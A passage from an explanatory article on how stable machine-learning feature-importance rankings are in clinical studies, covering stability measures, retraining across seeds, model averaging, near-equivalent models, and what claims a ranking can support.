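$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Identical orders score 1 and opposite orders −1. Between runs 1 and 2, albumin moves two places, and NT-proBNP and age move one each. The squares add up to 6, and the correlation is 1 − 36/210 = 0.83.

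**Top-k overlap**, or the Jaccard index, is the measure used earlier for top-five lists. It is the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both, and it ignores everything below place k. The top three in runs 1 and 2 share creatinine and NT-proBNP and contain four distinct features, so the overlap is 0.5.

**Kuncheva's index** corrects for the features that two lists share by chance. Two random lists of k features out of d share k²/d on average. For lists that share r features, the formula that Hamer and Dupont (2021), in *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure*, give reduces to

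$$K = \frac{r - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d}$$

and with several runs the index is the average over all pairs. Runs 1 and 2 share two features when chance alone would give 1.5, so K = 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. If the two lists came from 100 features instead of six, K would be 0.66. The correction matters most when there are few features to choose from. Two top-three lists drawn from only four features always share at least two, so their overlap cannot fall below 0.5, while Kuncheva's index can fall to −0.33.

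**Kendall's W** summarises m rankings at once:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

S is the sum of the squared distances of the features' rank totals from their average. Here the totals are 4, 7, 8, 11, 16 and 17, so S = 133.5 and W = 0.85. W is a rescaled version of the average Spearman correlation between runs, which equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), or 0.77 here. Reporting both adds no information. With few runs, W can make the agreement look stronger than it is. For example, two unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.5.

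Two rankings can correlate highly over all features and still disagree completely about the top ones. For example, if a second ranking of 47 features swaps those in places 1 to 5 with those in places 6 to 10, so that each of the ten moves five places, the two top-five lists share no features, but the Spearman correlation is still 0.986.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* found this pattern in real data. The study used 5,964 shipments of medical supplies and 47 features to predict whether a shipment went by air. It trained six models under 20 random seeds and compared their average SHAP rankings. The full rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 between models, mainly because every model gave most features almost no importance. The overlap of the top five features averaged only 0.44.

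The choice of measure also changed which model looked most stable when retrained. Over all 47 features, logistic regression was the most stable, with an average correlation of 0.92 between seeds, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree ensembles. The many nearly useless features at the bottom of the ensembles' rankings often changed places. On the top five features, the ensembles were the most stable of the six models.

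The six models differed slightly in accuracy, which weakens the study as evidence that equally good models disagree. Their accuracy ranged from 83.3 to 86.8 percent, and the random forest beat every linear and neural model in statistical tests. The ensembles and the largest network gave the most importance to a shipment's quantity, weight and price, while the weaker models gave more to its destination. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in model quality.

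Top-k measures also don't account for similarity between features. If A drops out of the top five, the overlap falls by the same amount whether a near-copy of A or a column of random numbers replaces it. Computing the overlap again on groups, with A and its copy counted as one entry, distinguishes the two cases.

Measures that emphasise order can understate stability. Hamer and Dupont describe an algorithm that always selects the same 20 features and gives them nearly equal weight. The correlation between the weights is 0.97, but a rank measure that penalises movement near the top more heavily gives only 0.47, because the order of the 20 features is random. For a clinical ranking, it seems best to choose k before seeing any results and to report the top-k overlap, for single features and for groups, alongside the Spearman correlation.

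### Retraining on the same inputs

Before changing any variable, an analyst needs to know how much the ranking moves when only the random seed changes. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, surveys this in 77 public data sets. For each one, they trained 20 boosting models with different seeds, ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP, and compared every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a data set as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10 percent of the models (at least three of the 20) put the two features in the less common order.

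By this definition, 52 of the 77 data sets, or 68 percent, were unstable. The share was 35 percent among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent among those with 20 or more. Six of the nine health-related data sets were unstable.

The 68 percent figure counts data sets with a swap anywhere in the ranking, including one between two features that hardly matter, although the paper's introduction presents it as the share in which the most important feature changes with the seed. Data sets with more features also have more pairs, and so more chances to qualify. The paper calls 68 percent a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true swap rate is just above 10 percent. But a pair with a true rate of 5 percent will cross that line about one time in 13, so a data set with dozens of such pairs would probably count as unstable. The survey shows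 that swaps between correlated features are common, but it gives little evidence of how often a published top five would change.

Features swap when they are both correlated and similarly important; correlation alone is not enough. On a data set of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet no pair of features was unstable, because age was about three times as important as credit history length. In the breast cancer data, the average area of the cell nuclei and the average number of concave points on their outlines had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped in only 2 percent of comparisons.

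The researchers first gave each seed its own split into training and test patients, and found 162 unstable pairs among the 435 in the breast cancer data. When they scored every model on the same test patients, the number fell to 102. Changing the seed has no effect if the algorithm has no randomness. Boosting that uses all rows and columns for every tree produces the same model each time, which probably explains why Oka and Takefuji saw identical XGBoost rankings for every seed. In that case the analyst can retrain on random subsets of the patients, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads did with 80 percent subsets. They found 45 unstable pairs that way, compared with 67 when the randomness came from inside the algorithm.

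### Averaging over independently trained models

When two features are similar, chance decides which one a boosting model favours, so averaging the scores of many models should cancel much of this randomness. Caraker and colleagues propose and test one such method, DASH. It trains 200 boosting models with randomly chosen settings, keeps those that predict nearly as well as the best one, picks up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values.

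Stability here is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from 50 repetitions of the whole procedure on the same data. The table shows results for the breast cancer data and for a data set of 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features.

| Source of the ranking | Breast cancer | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned boosting models | 0.376 | 0.840 |
| Best of 200 boosting models | 0.339 | not reported |
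| One very large boosting model | not reported | 0.721 |
| Average over models with different seeds | 0.862 | 0.924 |
| Average over the best-predicting models | not reported | 0.976 |
| DASH | 0.925 | 0.964 |
| Random forest | 0.922 | not reported |

On the breast cancer data, averaging raised stability from 0.376 to 0.925. The baseline is low partly because each repetition picked the best of 30 sets of tuning options, and the best set varied between repetitions. Choosing from 200 sets made this slightly worse. The baseline is realistic, since many papers report a single model tuned this way, but the gap comes from the selection as well as the training.

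Training one larger boosting model instead of many separate ones made rankings less stable, probably because importance becomes concentrated over long sequences of trees. The larger model's stability score was 0.721 on the superconductor data, below that of the ordinary tuned model. On simulated data with groups of features correlated at 0.9, it scored 0.938, against 0.958 for a tuned model and 0.977 for DASH.

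The evidence for averaging is much stronger than the evidence for DASH in particular. On the simulated data, averaging over seeds did as well as DASH. On the superconductors, averaging the best-predicting models did better than DASH. On breast cancer, an ordinary random forest, which also averages over independent trees, nearly matched it. The simulated results also show again that correlation over all features can be high even when the top features change. The tuned boosting model had a stability of 0.958 by that measure, but its overlap on the top five was only about 0.55, against 0.86 for DASH.

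Averaging can't remove the variation that comes from the particular sample. In an experiment that crossed seven simulated data sets with seven model seeds, the data accounted for 38 percent of the variation in a tuned model's importance scores, and the choice of model for 41 percent. With DASH, the model's share fell to 16 percent and the data's share rose to 74 percent. An averaged ranking therefore describes one data set more stably, but it still needs intervals that account for new patients.

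A ranking based on retraining also describes the training procedure rather than any single model. A hospital that wants to know what its deployed boosting model relies on needs that model's own importance scores, even though retraining would change them.

### Why no ranking can do everything

*The Attribution Impossibility* explains why averaging helps but cannot produce a full order. The proof needs exact definitions of the three properties mentioned earlier:

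- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same whichever of the trained models it describes.
- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

The only assumption is that, for any two features in a correlated group, some trained model scores one higher and some other trained model scores the other higher. The proof is then short:

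1. Pick two such features, j and k, and two models that score them in opposite orders.
2. Because the ranking is complete, it has to put one of them on top. Call that one j.
3. Because it is stable, it puts j on top for both models.
4. Because it is faithful, it has to put k on top for the model that scores k higher, which contradicts step 3.

The assumption is the substantive part of the argument. Its justification starts with two features that play identical roles in the data and an algorithm that treats all columns alike. Swapping the two columns would produce a mirror-image model that was just as likely to come out of training, so each order appears half the time, and any fixed order is wrong for half of the models.

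Real features rarely play exactly identical roles, and it is unclear how close they have to be. The paper's simulations used pairs with a correlation of 0.9 and slightly different effects. When the two coefficients differed by 0.2, the order flipped at a rate of 48 percent in one experiment and never flipped in another. The theorem doesn't depend on how close the roles must be, but the number of real feature pairs it covers does.

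An analyst has to give up stability, faithfulness or completeness. They can give up stability by reporting one model's order and saying that it applies only to that model, or give up faithfulness by fixing the order with an outside rule, such as alphabetical order. Reporting a tie gives up completeness. For a medical reader, this is usually the least harmful choice, because it discards only an order that the next retraining might reverse.

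Under the paper's rule, two features are tied if the average difference between their scores across M models is less than 1.96 times its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √M. For example, the nuclei's largest perimeter and largest area had mean absolute SHAP values of 0.940 and 0.901 over 50 models. The gap is only about 0.15 times the standard deviation of the difference, so a single model reverses the average order about 44 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, it takes about 120 models to reduce the chance of a wrong order to 5 percent. Those extra models would only show that one feature scores 4 percent higher than the other, so it is sensible to report a tie.

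With enough retrained models, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, so it helps to decide in advance what gap is too small to matter. Ties can also form chains, where X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X clearly ranks above Z. Rank intervals, computed with one row per retrained model, represent these chains better than a list of tied groups.

### Near-equivalent models

Changing the seed explores only the models that one algorithm happens to produce. Near-equivalent models are all the models that predict about equally well, however someone arrived at them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici defined the collection in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018):

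$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\mathrm{ref}},Z) + \epsilon\}$$

Here L is the prediction error, Z is a random patient's data, and F is a class of models, such as all linear models. The reference model f_ref could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses, and ε is how much more error than f_ref the analyst will accept. Fisher and colleagues report the range of each feature's importance scores across all models in F within this error limit, rather than a single score, and call this range model class reliance.

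Suppose the inputs in the running example are A, one equally good copy of A, and B. Among linear models that explain at least 75.6 percent of the variance, one percentage point less than the best, A's mean absolute SHAP ranges from 0.11 to 0.48, and B's from 0.32 to 0.48.

| Model | Variance explained | A | Copy | B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 76.6% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.40 | B, then A and copy tied |
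| Highest score for A | 75.6% | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.40 | A, B, copy |
| Lowest score for A | 75.6% | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.40 | copy, B, A |

If the data contain only A and B, the same tolerance gives A a range of 0.48 to 0.64, and A ranks first in every acceptable model. Adding the copy makes almost any order defensible.

Separate ranges don't show that A scores high only when its copy scores low. In *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), Dong and Rudin plot each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature. A downward-sloping cloud for two features suggests that they can replace each other.

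The ranges also depend on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly et al., 2023) shows that importance measures computed over near-equivalent models change when the data are resampled. It proposes reporting a distribution of importance that accounts for both the choice of model and the sample.

The result also depends on the class of models the analyst searches. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) scaled permutation importance so that 0 means no importance and 1 the highest. On one data set, a yes-or-no feature about prior offences scored near 1 in some near-optimal small decision trees and near 0 in most of the others. When the search covered several types of model, most of the feature's scores fell between 0.25 and 0.6.

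*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) studies software that builds models automatically. It uses the term "explanation hackability" for the risk that someone picks, from many equally accurate models, the one whose ranking supports a preferred conclusion. The paper finds the feature that the largest share of near-optimal models treat as important, then measures the share that do not treat it as important.

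Some clinical papers now compare rankings across near-equivalent models, but the tests aren't always demanding. Deshmukh, Mahajan and Wani (2026), in *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder*, surveyed 1,600 adults in informal settlements in Pune, India. They compared the SHAP rankings of their three best tree models and reported Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.95, which they call highly concordant. All three were boosting models trained on the same complete data set, so one would expect them to agree more than models of different types. With 18 features, the correlation would still be 0.94 if the top three swapped places with the next three, so the overlap between the models' top-three lists would have been more informative.

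### Changing the inputs

The tests so far keep the feature set fixed. The following procedure changes it and distinguishes the rank changes that overlapping features should cause from those that need an explanation.

1. **Fix everything else.** Keep the same patients, the same importance score, the same tuning procedure and the same test patients throughout.
2. **Measure the ordinary movement.** Train the original model with 20 seeds, or on 20 random subsets of the patients if the algorithm has no randomness, and rank the features each time.
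3. **Write down predictions.** For each planned change, name the features that should rise or fall.
4. **Change one thing at a time.** Drop each of the five leading features in turn. Drop each group of related features as a whole. Add a column of pure noise. Add a variable that an earlier step left out.
5. **Refit.** Repeat the tuning and train 20 models for each new feature set.
6. **Compare only the common features.** Strike out any feature that appears in just one of the two lists and renumber the rest, so that a deletion at the top does not count as everyone moving up a place.
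7. **Judge the movement** against the movement in step 2, and then against the predictions.

Five single deletions, two group deletions, one noise column and one added variable make nine changes, or 200 models including the original ones. For a data set of a few thousand patients, training them usually takes an afternoon.

**Predicting what should rise.** For linear models, a standard result in regression gives the prediction exactly. If feature j has coefficient a_j and the analyst drops it, the coefficient of each remaining feature k becomes

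$$a_k^{\text{new}} = a_k + \gamma_k\,a_j$$

where γ_k is the coefficient of k in a regression that predicts j from all the remaining features. With A, one equally good copy and B, that regression gives the copy 0.9 and B nothing. Dropping A therefore raises the copy's coefficient from 0.368 to 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.7, and B keeps its 0.5. The formula predicts falls as well. For the negatively correlated pair C and D, dropping D takes C from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

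The formula is only a guide for tree ensembles. The analyst can train a forest to predict the dropped feature from the others, and the features that this forest uses most are the likely substitutes. Neither approach detects features that work only in combination, such as the two coins, so the analyst has to make those predictions from clinical knowledge.

The next table shows the procedure applied to the best possible linear model with A, one equally good copy, B, and a weak independent feature E whose correlation with the outcome is 0.3. Features are ordered by permutation importance.

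| Change | Common features before | Common features after |
|---|---|---|
| Drop A | B, copy, E | copy, B, E |
| Drop B | A and copy tied, E | no change |
| Drop A and the copy | B, E | no change |
| Add a second copy of A | B, A and copy tied, E | B, E, A and copy tied |
| Add pure noise | B, A and copy tied, E | no change |

The order changes twice, and anyone who knows that A and its copies overlap could have predicted both changes. The procedure therefore confirms that A and its copy can substitute for each other and that B and E are distinct from them.

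Creatinine's rise after Qian and colleagues deleted eGFR fits this pattern. The formula for eGFR would not have explained a similar rise in albumin or C3. In the study of IgA nephropathy, an obvious test would be to add the omitted kappa deposits. Lambda's score should then fall, kappa should appear close to it, and the other features should hardly move.

**Judging the size of a change.** The 20 original rankings form 190 pairs, and the average top-five overlap across those pairs is the ordinary level of agreement. Comparing each original ranking with each of the 20 new ones gives 400 pairs. If the original rankings agree with one another at 0.80 on average and with the new ones at 0.78, the change in inputs had no noticeable effect. If the second figure is 0.45, the change clearly reordered the top features. Comparing only one original and one new model that share a seed would be a mistake,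 since they still differ by chance.

Comparing each feature's average rank before and after the inputs change shows which features moved. Suppose a feature has an average rank of 4.2 over the original seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and an average rank of 6.9 after an input is deleted. That shift of 2.7 places is well outside the usual spread between seeds. A shift from 4.2 to 4.6 may be statistically detectable with enough seeds, but it is smaller than the typical difference between two runs of the same model.

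**A noise column** contains random numbers, and features that don't reliably score above it should not be ranked. Impurity importance favours features with many distinct values, so a continuous random column sets an unfairly high threshold for a yes-or-no feature. A shuffled copy of the real column is a fairer comparison. The noise column's score is itself random, so the analyst should draw a new column for each seed and use a high percentile of the scores as the threshold. Under ordinary permutation importance, a useless feature can still score above the threshold if it is correlated with a useful one. Adding the noise column should not change the order of the other features. If it changes their order more than a new seed does, the ranking probably depends on chance.

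Unpredicted movement in the ranking is a warning sign. It can mean that several variables together substitute for the dropped one although none of them does so alone, which a table of pairwise correlations would miss. If dropping a whole group of variables makes a feature outside it jump in the ranking, the group is probably incomplete. Unpredicted movement can also come from too few patients or an error in the data. The procedure can only test recorded variables, so a ranking that passes may still change when a new study measures other variables.

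### Remove-and-retrain studies

Remove-and-retrain studies, often called ROAR, are easy to confuse with the procedure above, which also deletes features and refits the model. They delete the top-ranked features, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. If accuracy falls further than after deleting the same number of randomly chosen features, the ranking has found features that prediction needs.

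The accuracy a model loses when an input is deleted can be unrelated to whether the remaining inputs change order. In the model with A, one copy of A, and B, deleting A lowers the explained variance only from 76.6 to 74 percent, yet it moves the copy above B. Deleting B lowers the explained variance to 51.6 percent, but A and the copy stay level.

The test's result can also depend on how many features the researcher deletes, for example when one ranking puts B first and another puts A and its copy first.

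| Features deleted | Ranking B, A, copy | Ranking A, copy, B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| First | 51.6% | 74.0% |
| First two | 49.0% | 25.0% |

The ranking with B on top looks better after one deletion, because the model has lost more performance, but the ranking with A on top looks better after two. A remove-and-retrain curve should therefore cover several numbers of deletions, and overlapping features will often make the curves of two rankings cross.

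In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP rankings of 13 features in models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The rankings barely changed across seeds and data splits, with Spearman correlations from 0.989 to 1. Removing the top features and retraining hurt predictions more than removing random ones. Rankings by gain and by permutation importance did about as well on this test, so it confirmed that the top features mattered but did not show that SHAP ranked them better.

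The remove-and-retrain test was most useful for finding mistakes. At one stage, the team's encoding of skill difficulty leaked the correct answer into the training data. The leaked feature took 36 percent of the total SHAP importance, while the area under the curve on new students dropped from about 0.77 to 0.63. The test failed, which led the team to the error, and it passed once they fixed the encoding.

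They also found that 176,103 of the 459,208 rows in the public data repeated an answer that was already there. Removing the repeats changed the order of the features. Retraining on the faulty file with new seeds would not have revealed this, since every run would have learned from the same duplicates. Xie and Tummala (2025), in *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics*, compared boosting methods on glucose, air-quality and energy data and reached a similar conclusion, that stable feature importance does not guarantee reliable predictions.

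## From a ranking to a clinical statement

Even when a feature ranking stays the same after retraining and changes to the inputs, it supports only some of the claims people make about it. Suppose serum albumin ranks second among the eight features in a kidney model. The table lists what a paper might say about albumin and the evidence each statement needs.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
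| "The model relied on albumin more than on age." | Permutation importance or interventional SHAP for that model |
| "Albumin is associated with kidney decline." | A univariate score with a confidence interval |
| "Albumin adds to prediction, given the other seven variables." | Drop-and-refit importance with an interval |
| "Albumin ranks second or third of these eight." | Rank intervals from retrained models |
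| "Albumin is the best biomarker of kidney decline." | A comparison in new patients with every serious rival, including variables missing from the model |
| "Low albumin drives kidney decline." | A study designed to find causes |
| "Doctors should try to raise albumin." | Normally a randomised trial of doing so |

An importance analysis can provide the evidence for the top four rows, but the bottom three need a different kind of study. "Best biomarker" is the most tempting of those three because it sounds like "ranked first", but a ranking compares only the variables someone chose to include. In the study of IgA nephropathy, the team had left out a close rival to the top-ranked antibody deposit.

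Xiong, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value*, show how to word a claim about added prediction. They followed 487 people after knee ligament reconstruction, 64 of whom ruptured a ligament again. Their logistic regression with 30 variables had an area under the curve of 0.739. Refitting it without the psychological questionnaires lowered the area by 0.031 (95 percent interval 0.007 to 0.058), while refitting it without the MRI or gait measurements did not lower it. They call this an incremental predictive contribution and suggest further research on psychological screening, but they do not conclude that fear of movement causes injuries.

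Their interval is less reliable than their wording. They cross-validated the models inside each bootstrap sample, so copies of the same patient could appear in both the training and test data, as in a bootstrapped random forest. This makes both models look better than they are, probably the larger one more so, and the interval may therefore overstate how much the questionnaires add.

Other papers turn a ranking into an account of how a disease works. Kang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, predicted which of 480 patients hospitalised with shingles would develop lasting nerve pain. The abstract makes a weaker claim than the title and describes a "preliminary outline" of a possible risk network. Even that claim is too strong, because four of the eight features come from three blood counts. They are the lymphocyte count and the ratios of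 neutrophils to lymphocytes, platelets to lymphocytes, and neutrophils to platelets. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the third exactly. The team had removed highly correlated variables, but a correlation check does not detect that one variable is the ratio of two others. How SHAP divides the credit among the four features is therefore partly arbitrary, and some of the reported "synergistic effects" may be arithmetic.

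### Why a stable ranking can still mislead

A confounder influences both a feature and the outcome, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose a hidden disease process has a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome. A blood marker K has a correlation of 0.8 with the process but no effect on the outcome, so its correlation with the outcome is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. In a model with K and the independent feature B from the running example, K has a permutation importance of 0.72 and B has 0.50. With enough patients, K ranks first in every retrained model, its rank interval contains only rank 1, and deleting other independent features never changes its rank. Yet a drug that lowered K would not help the patients. If someone later measured the hidden process and added it to the model, K's importance would fall to zero.

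Akaydın Gültürk and Genç (2026), in *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer*, tried to predict which of 225 women had high-grade tumours, whose cells look most abnormal. Age, albumin and the blood marker CA-125 together had an area under the curve of 0.687. But some types of endometrial tumour are high-grade by definition, and 93 percent of the tumours that were not endometrioid, the most common type, were high-grade. Among only the women with endometrioid tumours, the area under the curve fell to 0.390 (interval 0.257 to 0.524), which is no better than guessing.

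The endometrioid group included only about 20 high-grade tumours, so the estimate is imprecise, but even the top of its interval is below the result for the whole group. The three variables had apparently been detecting tumour type rather than grade. A SHAP chart for the whole group would have looked like a finding about grade. According to Akaydın Gültürk and Genç, applied papers often make the mistake of reporting feature scores without first showing that the model predicts adequately.

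### The Table 2 fallacy

The second table of a medical paper often lists the adjusted estimates for all the variables in one regression. Epidemiologists call the mistake of interpreting them all in the same way the Table 2 fallacy. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) explains why these estimates are not comparable.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with a model that adjusts for smoking and age:

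$$\text{log odds of stroke} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{HIV} + \beta_2\,\text{smoking} + \beta_3\,\text{age}$$

Suppose that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of infection, and that all three affect stroke. If nothing else is involved, the coefficients mean the following:

- β₁ is the total effect of HIV, because the model holds constant everything that confounds it.
- β₂ is only the direct effect of smoking. It leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely.
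- β₃ is only the direct effect of age, without its effects through smoking and HIV.

If an unmeasured factor U affects both smoking and stroke, the estimate for HIV is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only route from U to HIV. But the smoking coefficient now includes part of U's effect, and the age coefficient is wrong too, even though U is unrelated to age in the population. If older people and people with U both tend to smoke more, a young person who smokes heavily is more likely to have U than an old person who smokes as much. Comparing people who smoke equally therefore creates a link between age and U. In causal diagrams, a variable with two separate causes, like smoking here, is called a collider.

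Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the effect of the main exposure, or fitting a separate model for each variable. For example, the total effect of smoking would come from a model without HIV, and the total effect of age from a model with age alone. *Reflection on modern methods* likewise says that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, is stricter, calling the coefficients of adjustment variables "not worth reporting".

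An importance ranking has the same problem in a more persuasive form. For a linear model, the SHAP bar chart is the same table of coefficients, rescaled and sorted. Westreich and Greenland noted that machine learning methods do not produce easily interpretable coefficients, but SHAP now produces a column of numbers for those methods that readers can mistake for effects in the same way. The variables in a prediction model are also usually not chosen to estimate the effect of a main exposure, so readers can't safely interpret even one row as an effect.

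A real cause can fall to the bottom of the list. Suppose poor blood sugar control has a correlation of 0.6 with kidney damage, kidney damage has a correlation of 0.8 with later dialysis, and blood sugar affects dialysis only through the damage. The best model gives kidney damage a coefficient of 0.8 and blood sugar a coefficient of zero, so blood sugar ranks last, below even weak independent predictors. Yet its total effect is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and controlling it early could prevent the damage, so low importance is not a reason to stop treating a risk factor.

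### What happened to the breast cancer gene lists

Cancer researchers ran into these problems in the 2000s. Several teams measured the activity of thousands of genes in breast tumours and published gene signatures, which are lists of genes whose combined activity predicts whether the cancer will return. The lists hardly overlapped. Two of them, with 456 and 231 genes, shared only 17.

The mismatch might have arisen because the teams used different patients, equipment and methods. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed all three differences by using one data set of 96 patients and the method behind a well-known 70-gene list. That method ranks each gene by its own correlation with the outcome and keeps the top 70. They drew groups of 77 patients by bootstrapping and ranked the genes again for each group. On average, two top-70 lists shared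 about 12 genes. Two random lists would share fewer than one gene, so the rankings contained real information, but they varied too much for any single list to be called the set of genes that matters.

The top of the list was unstable because 1,234 of the 5,852 genes were related to the outcome, many of them about equally. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and with 77 patients each had a typical error of about 0.1, enough to change which genes ranked highest. Ein-Dor and colleagues also found seven other sets of 70 genes that predicted as well as the top 70, including one from places 701 to 770. With only 19 test patients, this shows that the sets were hard to tell apart, not that they were equally good. But in more than 70 percent of 1,000 random splits of the patients, at least one lower-ranked set matched the top 70.

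The 70-gene method used a univariate score, and most of the genes on its list still changed with a new sample of patients. This is a problem for Oka and Takefuji's advice to rank molecules by such scores.

The overlap between gene lists grows slowly with sample size. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that two breast cancer lists would typically share half their genes only if each study had several thousand patients. Kim, in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* (2009), checked this on 1,372 tumours pooled from eight studies. Two top-100 lists shared 1.3 percent of their genes when each came from 100 patients and 16.6 percent when each came from 600. Even the 16.6 percent overstates the overlap between independent studies, because two random groups of 600 from the same pool share about 44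 percent of their patients.

Predictions agreed with far fewer training patients than the lists did. In Kim's data, classifiers trained on different groups of 300 patients gave the same prediction for about 95 percent of test patients. But agreement between models does not guarantee accuracy, and even the best classifiers, trained on 500 patients, were wrong for about 35 percent of patients.

*Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2006) compared five published models on the same 295 patients and found that four of them largely agreed. Two that were then entering clinical use, the 70-gene profile and the recurrence score, put 81 percent of patients in the same risk group, compared with 53 percent expected by chance. For the other 56 patients, the risk group depended on which test was used.

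The models agreed best on aggressive tumours. Both tests put all 53 basal-like tumours in the high-risk group, but split the less aggressive luminal A tumours between risk groups. This may explain why Laas, Mallon and colleagues (2016) were more pessimistic in *Low Concordance between Gene Expression Signatures*. They compared eight signatures only on tumours that were positive for the estrogen receptor and negative for HER2, a group that includes most luminal A tumours.

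The lists were therefore useful for prediction even though they were poor guides to individual genes. *A robust prognostic signature for hormone-positive node-negative breast cancer* describes a 17-gene signature that shares one gene with the commercial recurrence score test and none with the commercial 70-gene test, yet performs similarly. It concludes that the problem has "many equivalent solutions". Ein-Dor and colleagues had already concluded in 2005 that the top 70 genes could not be considered the main candidates for drug targets.

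Much of the agreement came from one shared signal. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* found 524 genes linked to survival, and 71 percent of them closely followed proliferation, which is how fast tumour cells divide. In 2011, Venet, Dumont and Detours reported in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* that signatures unrelated to cancer also predicted survival, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice. Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, 28 did not predict survival significantly better than random sets of genes of the same size.

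They also ranked the 47 signatures by the strength of their link to outcome. These strengths had correlations of at least 0.97 across two groups of patients and two definitions of outcome, so the ranking was very stable. But a signature's strength depended almost entirely on how closely it followed proliferation, and adjusting for proliferation removed nearly all of the links. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not remove this dependence, because 58 percent of all measured genes correlated with proliferation.

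Adjusting for proliferation hides a real effect if a mechanism worsens cancer by making cells divide faster, just as adjusting for HIV hides part of the effect of smoking. Venet and colleagues' result shows that a link with survival is almost no evidence for the published mechanisms, though they may still be relevant to breast cancer.

### A ranking that shows its uncertainty

Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026) give an example of a candid ranking in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*. They studied 1,961 middle-aged and older people in four Mexican states. The outcome was having at least one of three problems: slow walking, a weak grip, or being unable to stand on one leg for ten seconds. Almost 79 percent had at least one. The 20 predictors were age, sex, body measurements, blood pressure, blood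 tests and two products of other variables. They left out walking speed, grip and balance as predictors because these define the outcome.

Logistic regression had an area under the curve of 0.751, and none of eight other methods did better. The team then produced the ranking as follows:

1. They chose a more heavily penalised version of the regression that predicted almost as well (0.749). A light penalty can give correlated variables large coefficients of opposite sign, while a heavier one spreads the credit among them.
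2. They calculated the SHAP values exactly instead of by sampling.
3. They refitted the model on 1,000 bootstrap samples and recorded the range of each feature's rank.
4. They compared the rankings of the 50 models from their cross-validation and got a Kendall's W of 0.95.
5. They scored each type of variable as a group, summing its SHAP values person by person.

| Feature | Rank of 20 | 95% rank interval |
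|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1–1 |
| Sex | 2 | 2–7 |
| Height | 3 | 2–6 |
| C-reactive protein | 6 | 2–9 |
| Body mass index | 12 | 8–20 |

The only firm conclusion the intervals support about order is that age ranks first. Sex, height and C-reactive protein could swap places. The team calls the ranks of the dominant predictors stable, but an interval from 2 to 7 is wide for that description. Body mass index could rank anywhere from eighth to last.

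On its own, the Kendall's W of 0.95 makes the ranking look much more stable than the bootstrap intervals do. Any two of the 50 models share about 90 percent of their training patients, so their rankings could hardly differ much. The bootstrap is a stricter test, and its intervals show that most of the lower ranks are uncertain.

The study's most useful comparison is between the importance of each type of variable and how much that type adds to prediction. The right-hand column gives the area under the curve as the team added the types one after another.

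| Type of variable | Summed SHAP importance | Area under the curve after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.317 | 0.734 |
| Body measurements | 0.272 | 0.750 |
| Blood pressure | 0.105 | 0.748 |
| Blood tests | 0.152 | 0.751 |
| Two product terms | 0.195 | 0.751 |

The product terms have more SHAP importance than the blood tests, but although the model relies on them, adding them did not measurably improve its predictions. One of them, body mass index multiplied by age, mostly repeats what the model already has. The team concludes from this that blood samples are probably a poor use of money for finding people with current deficits.

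In this study, summing importance within each type of variable settles how to divide credit inside a type, but not between types. Age's influence is split between two types because one of the product terms includes age. Sex and height are in different types, although the published averages imply a correlation of roughly 0.65 between them. The team varied the list of variables when measuring accuracy but did not rank the features again after removing one, so it is unknown where sex would rank without height. The ranking also comes from a different version of the model than the 0.751 figure, and another penalty would divide the credit differently.

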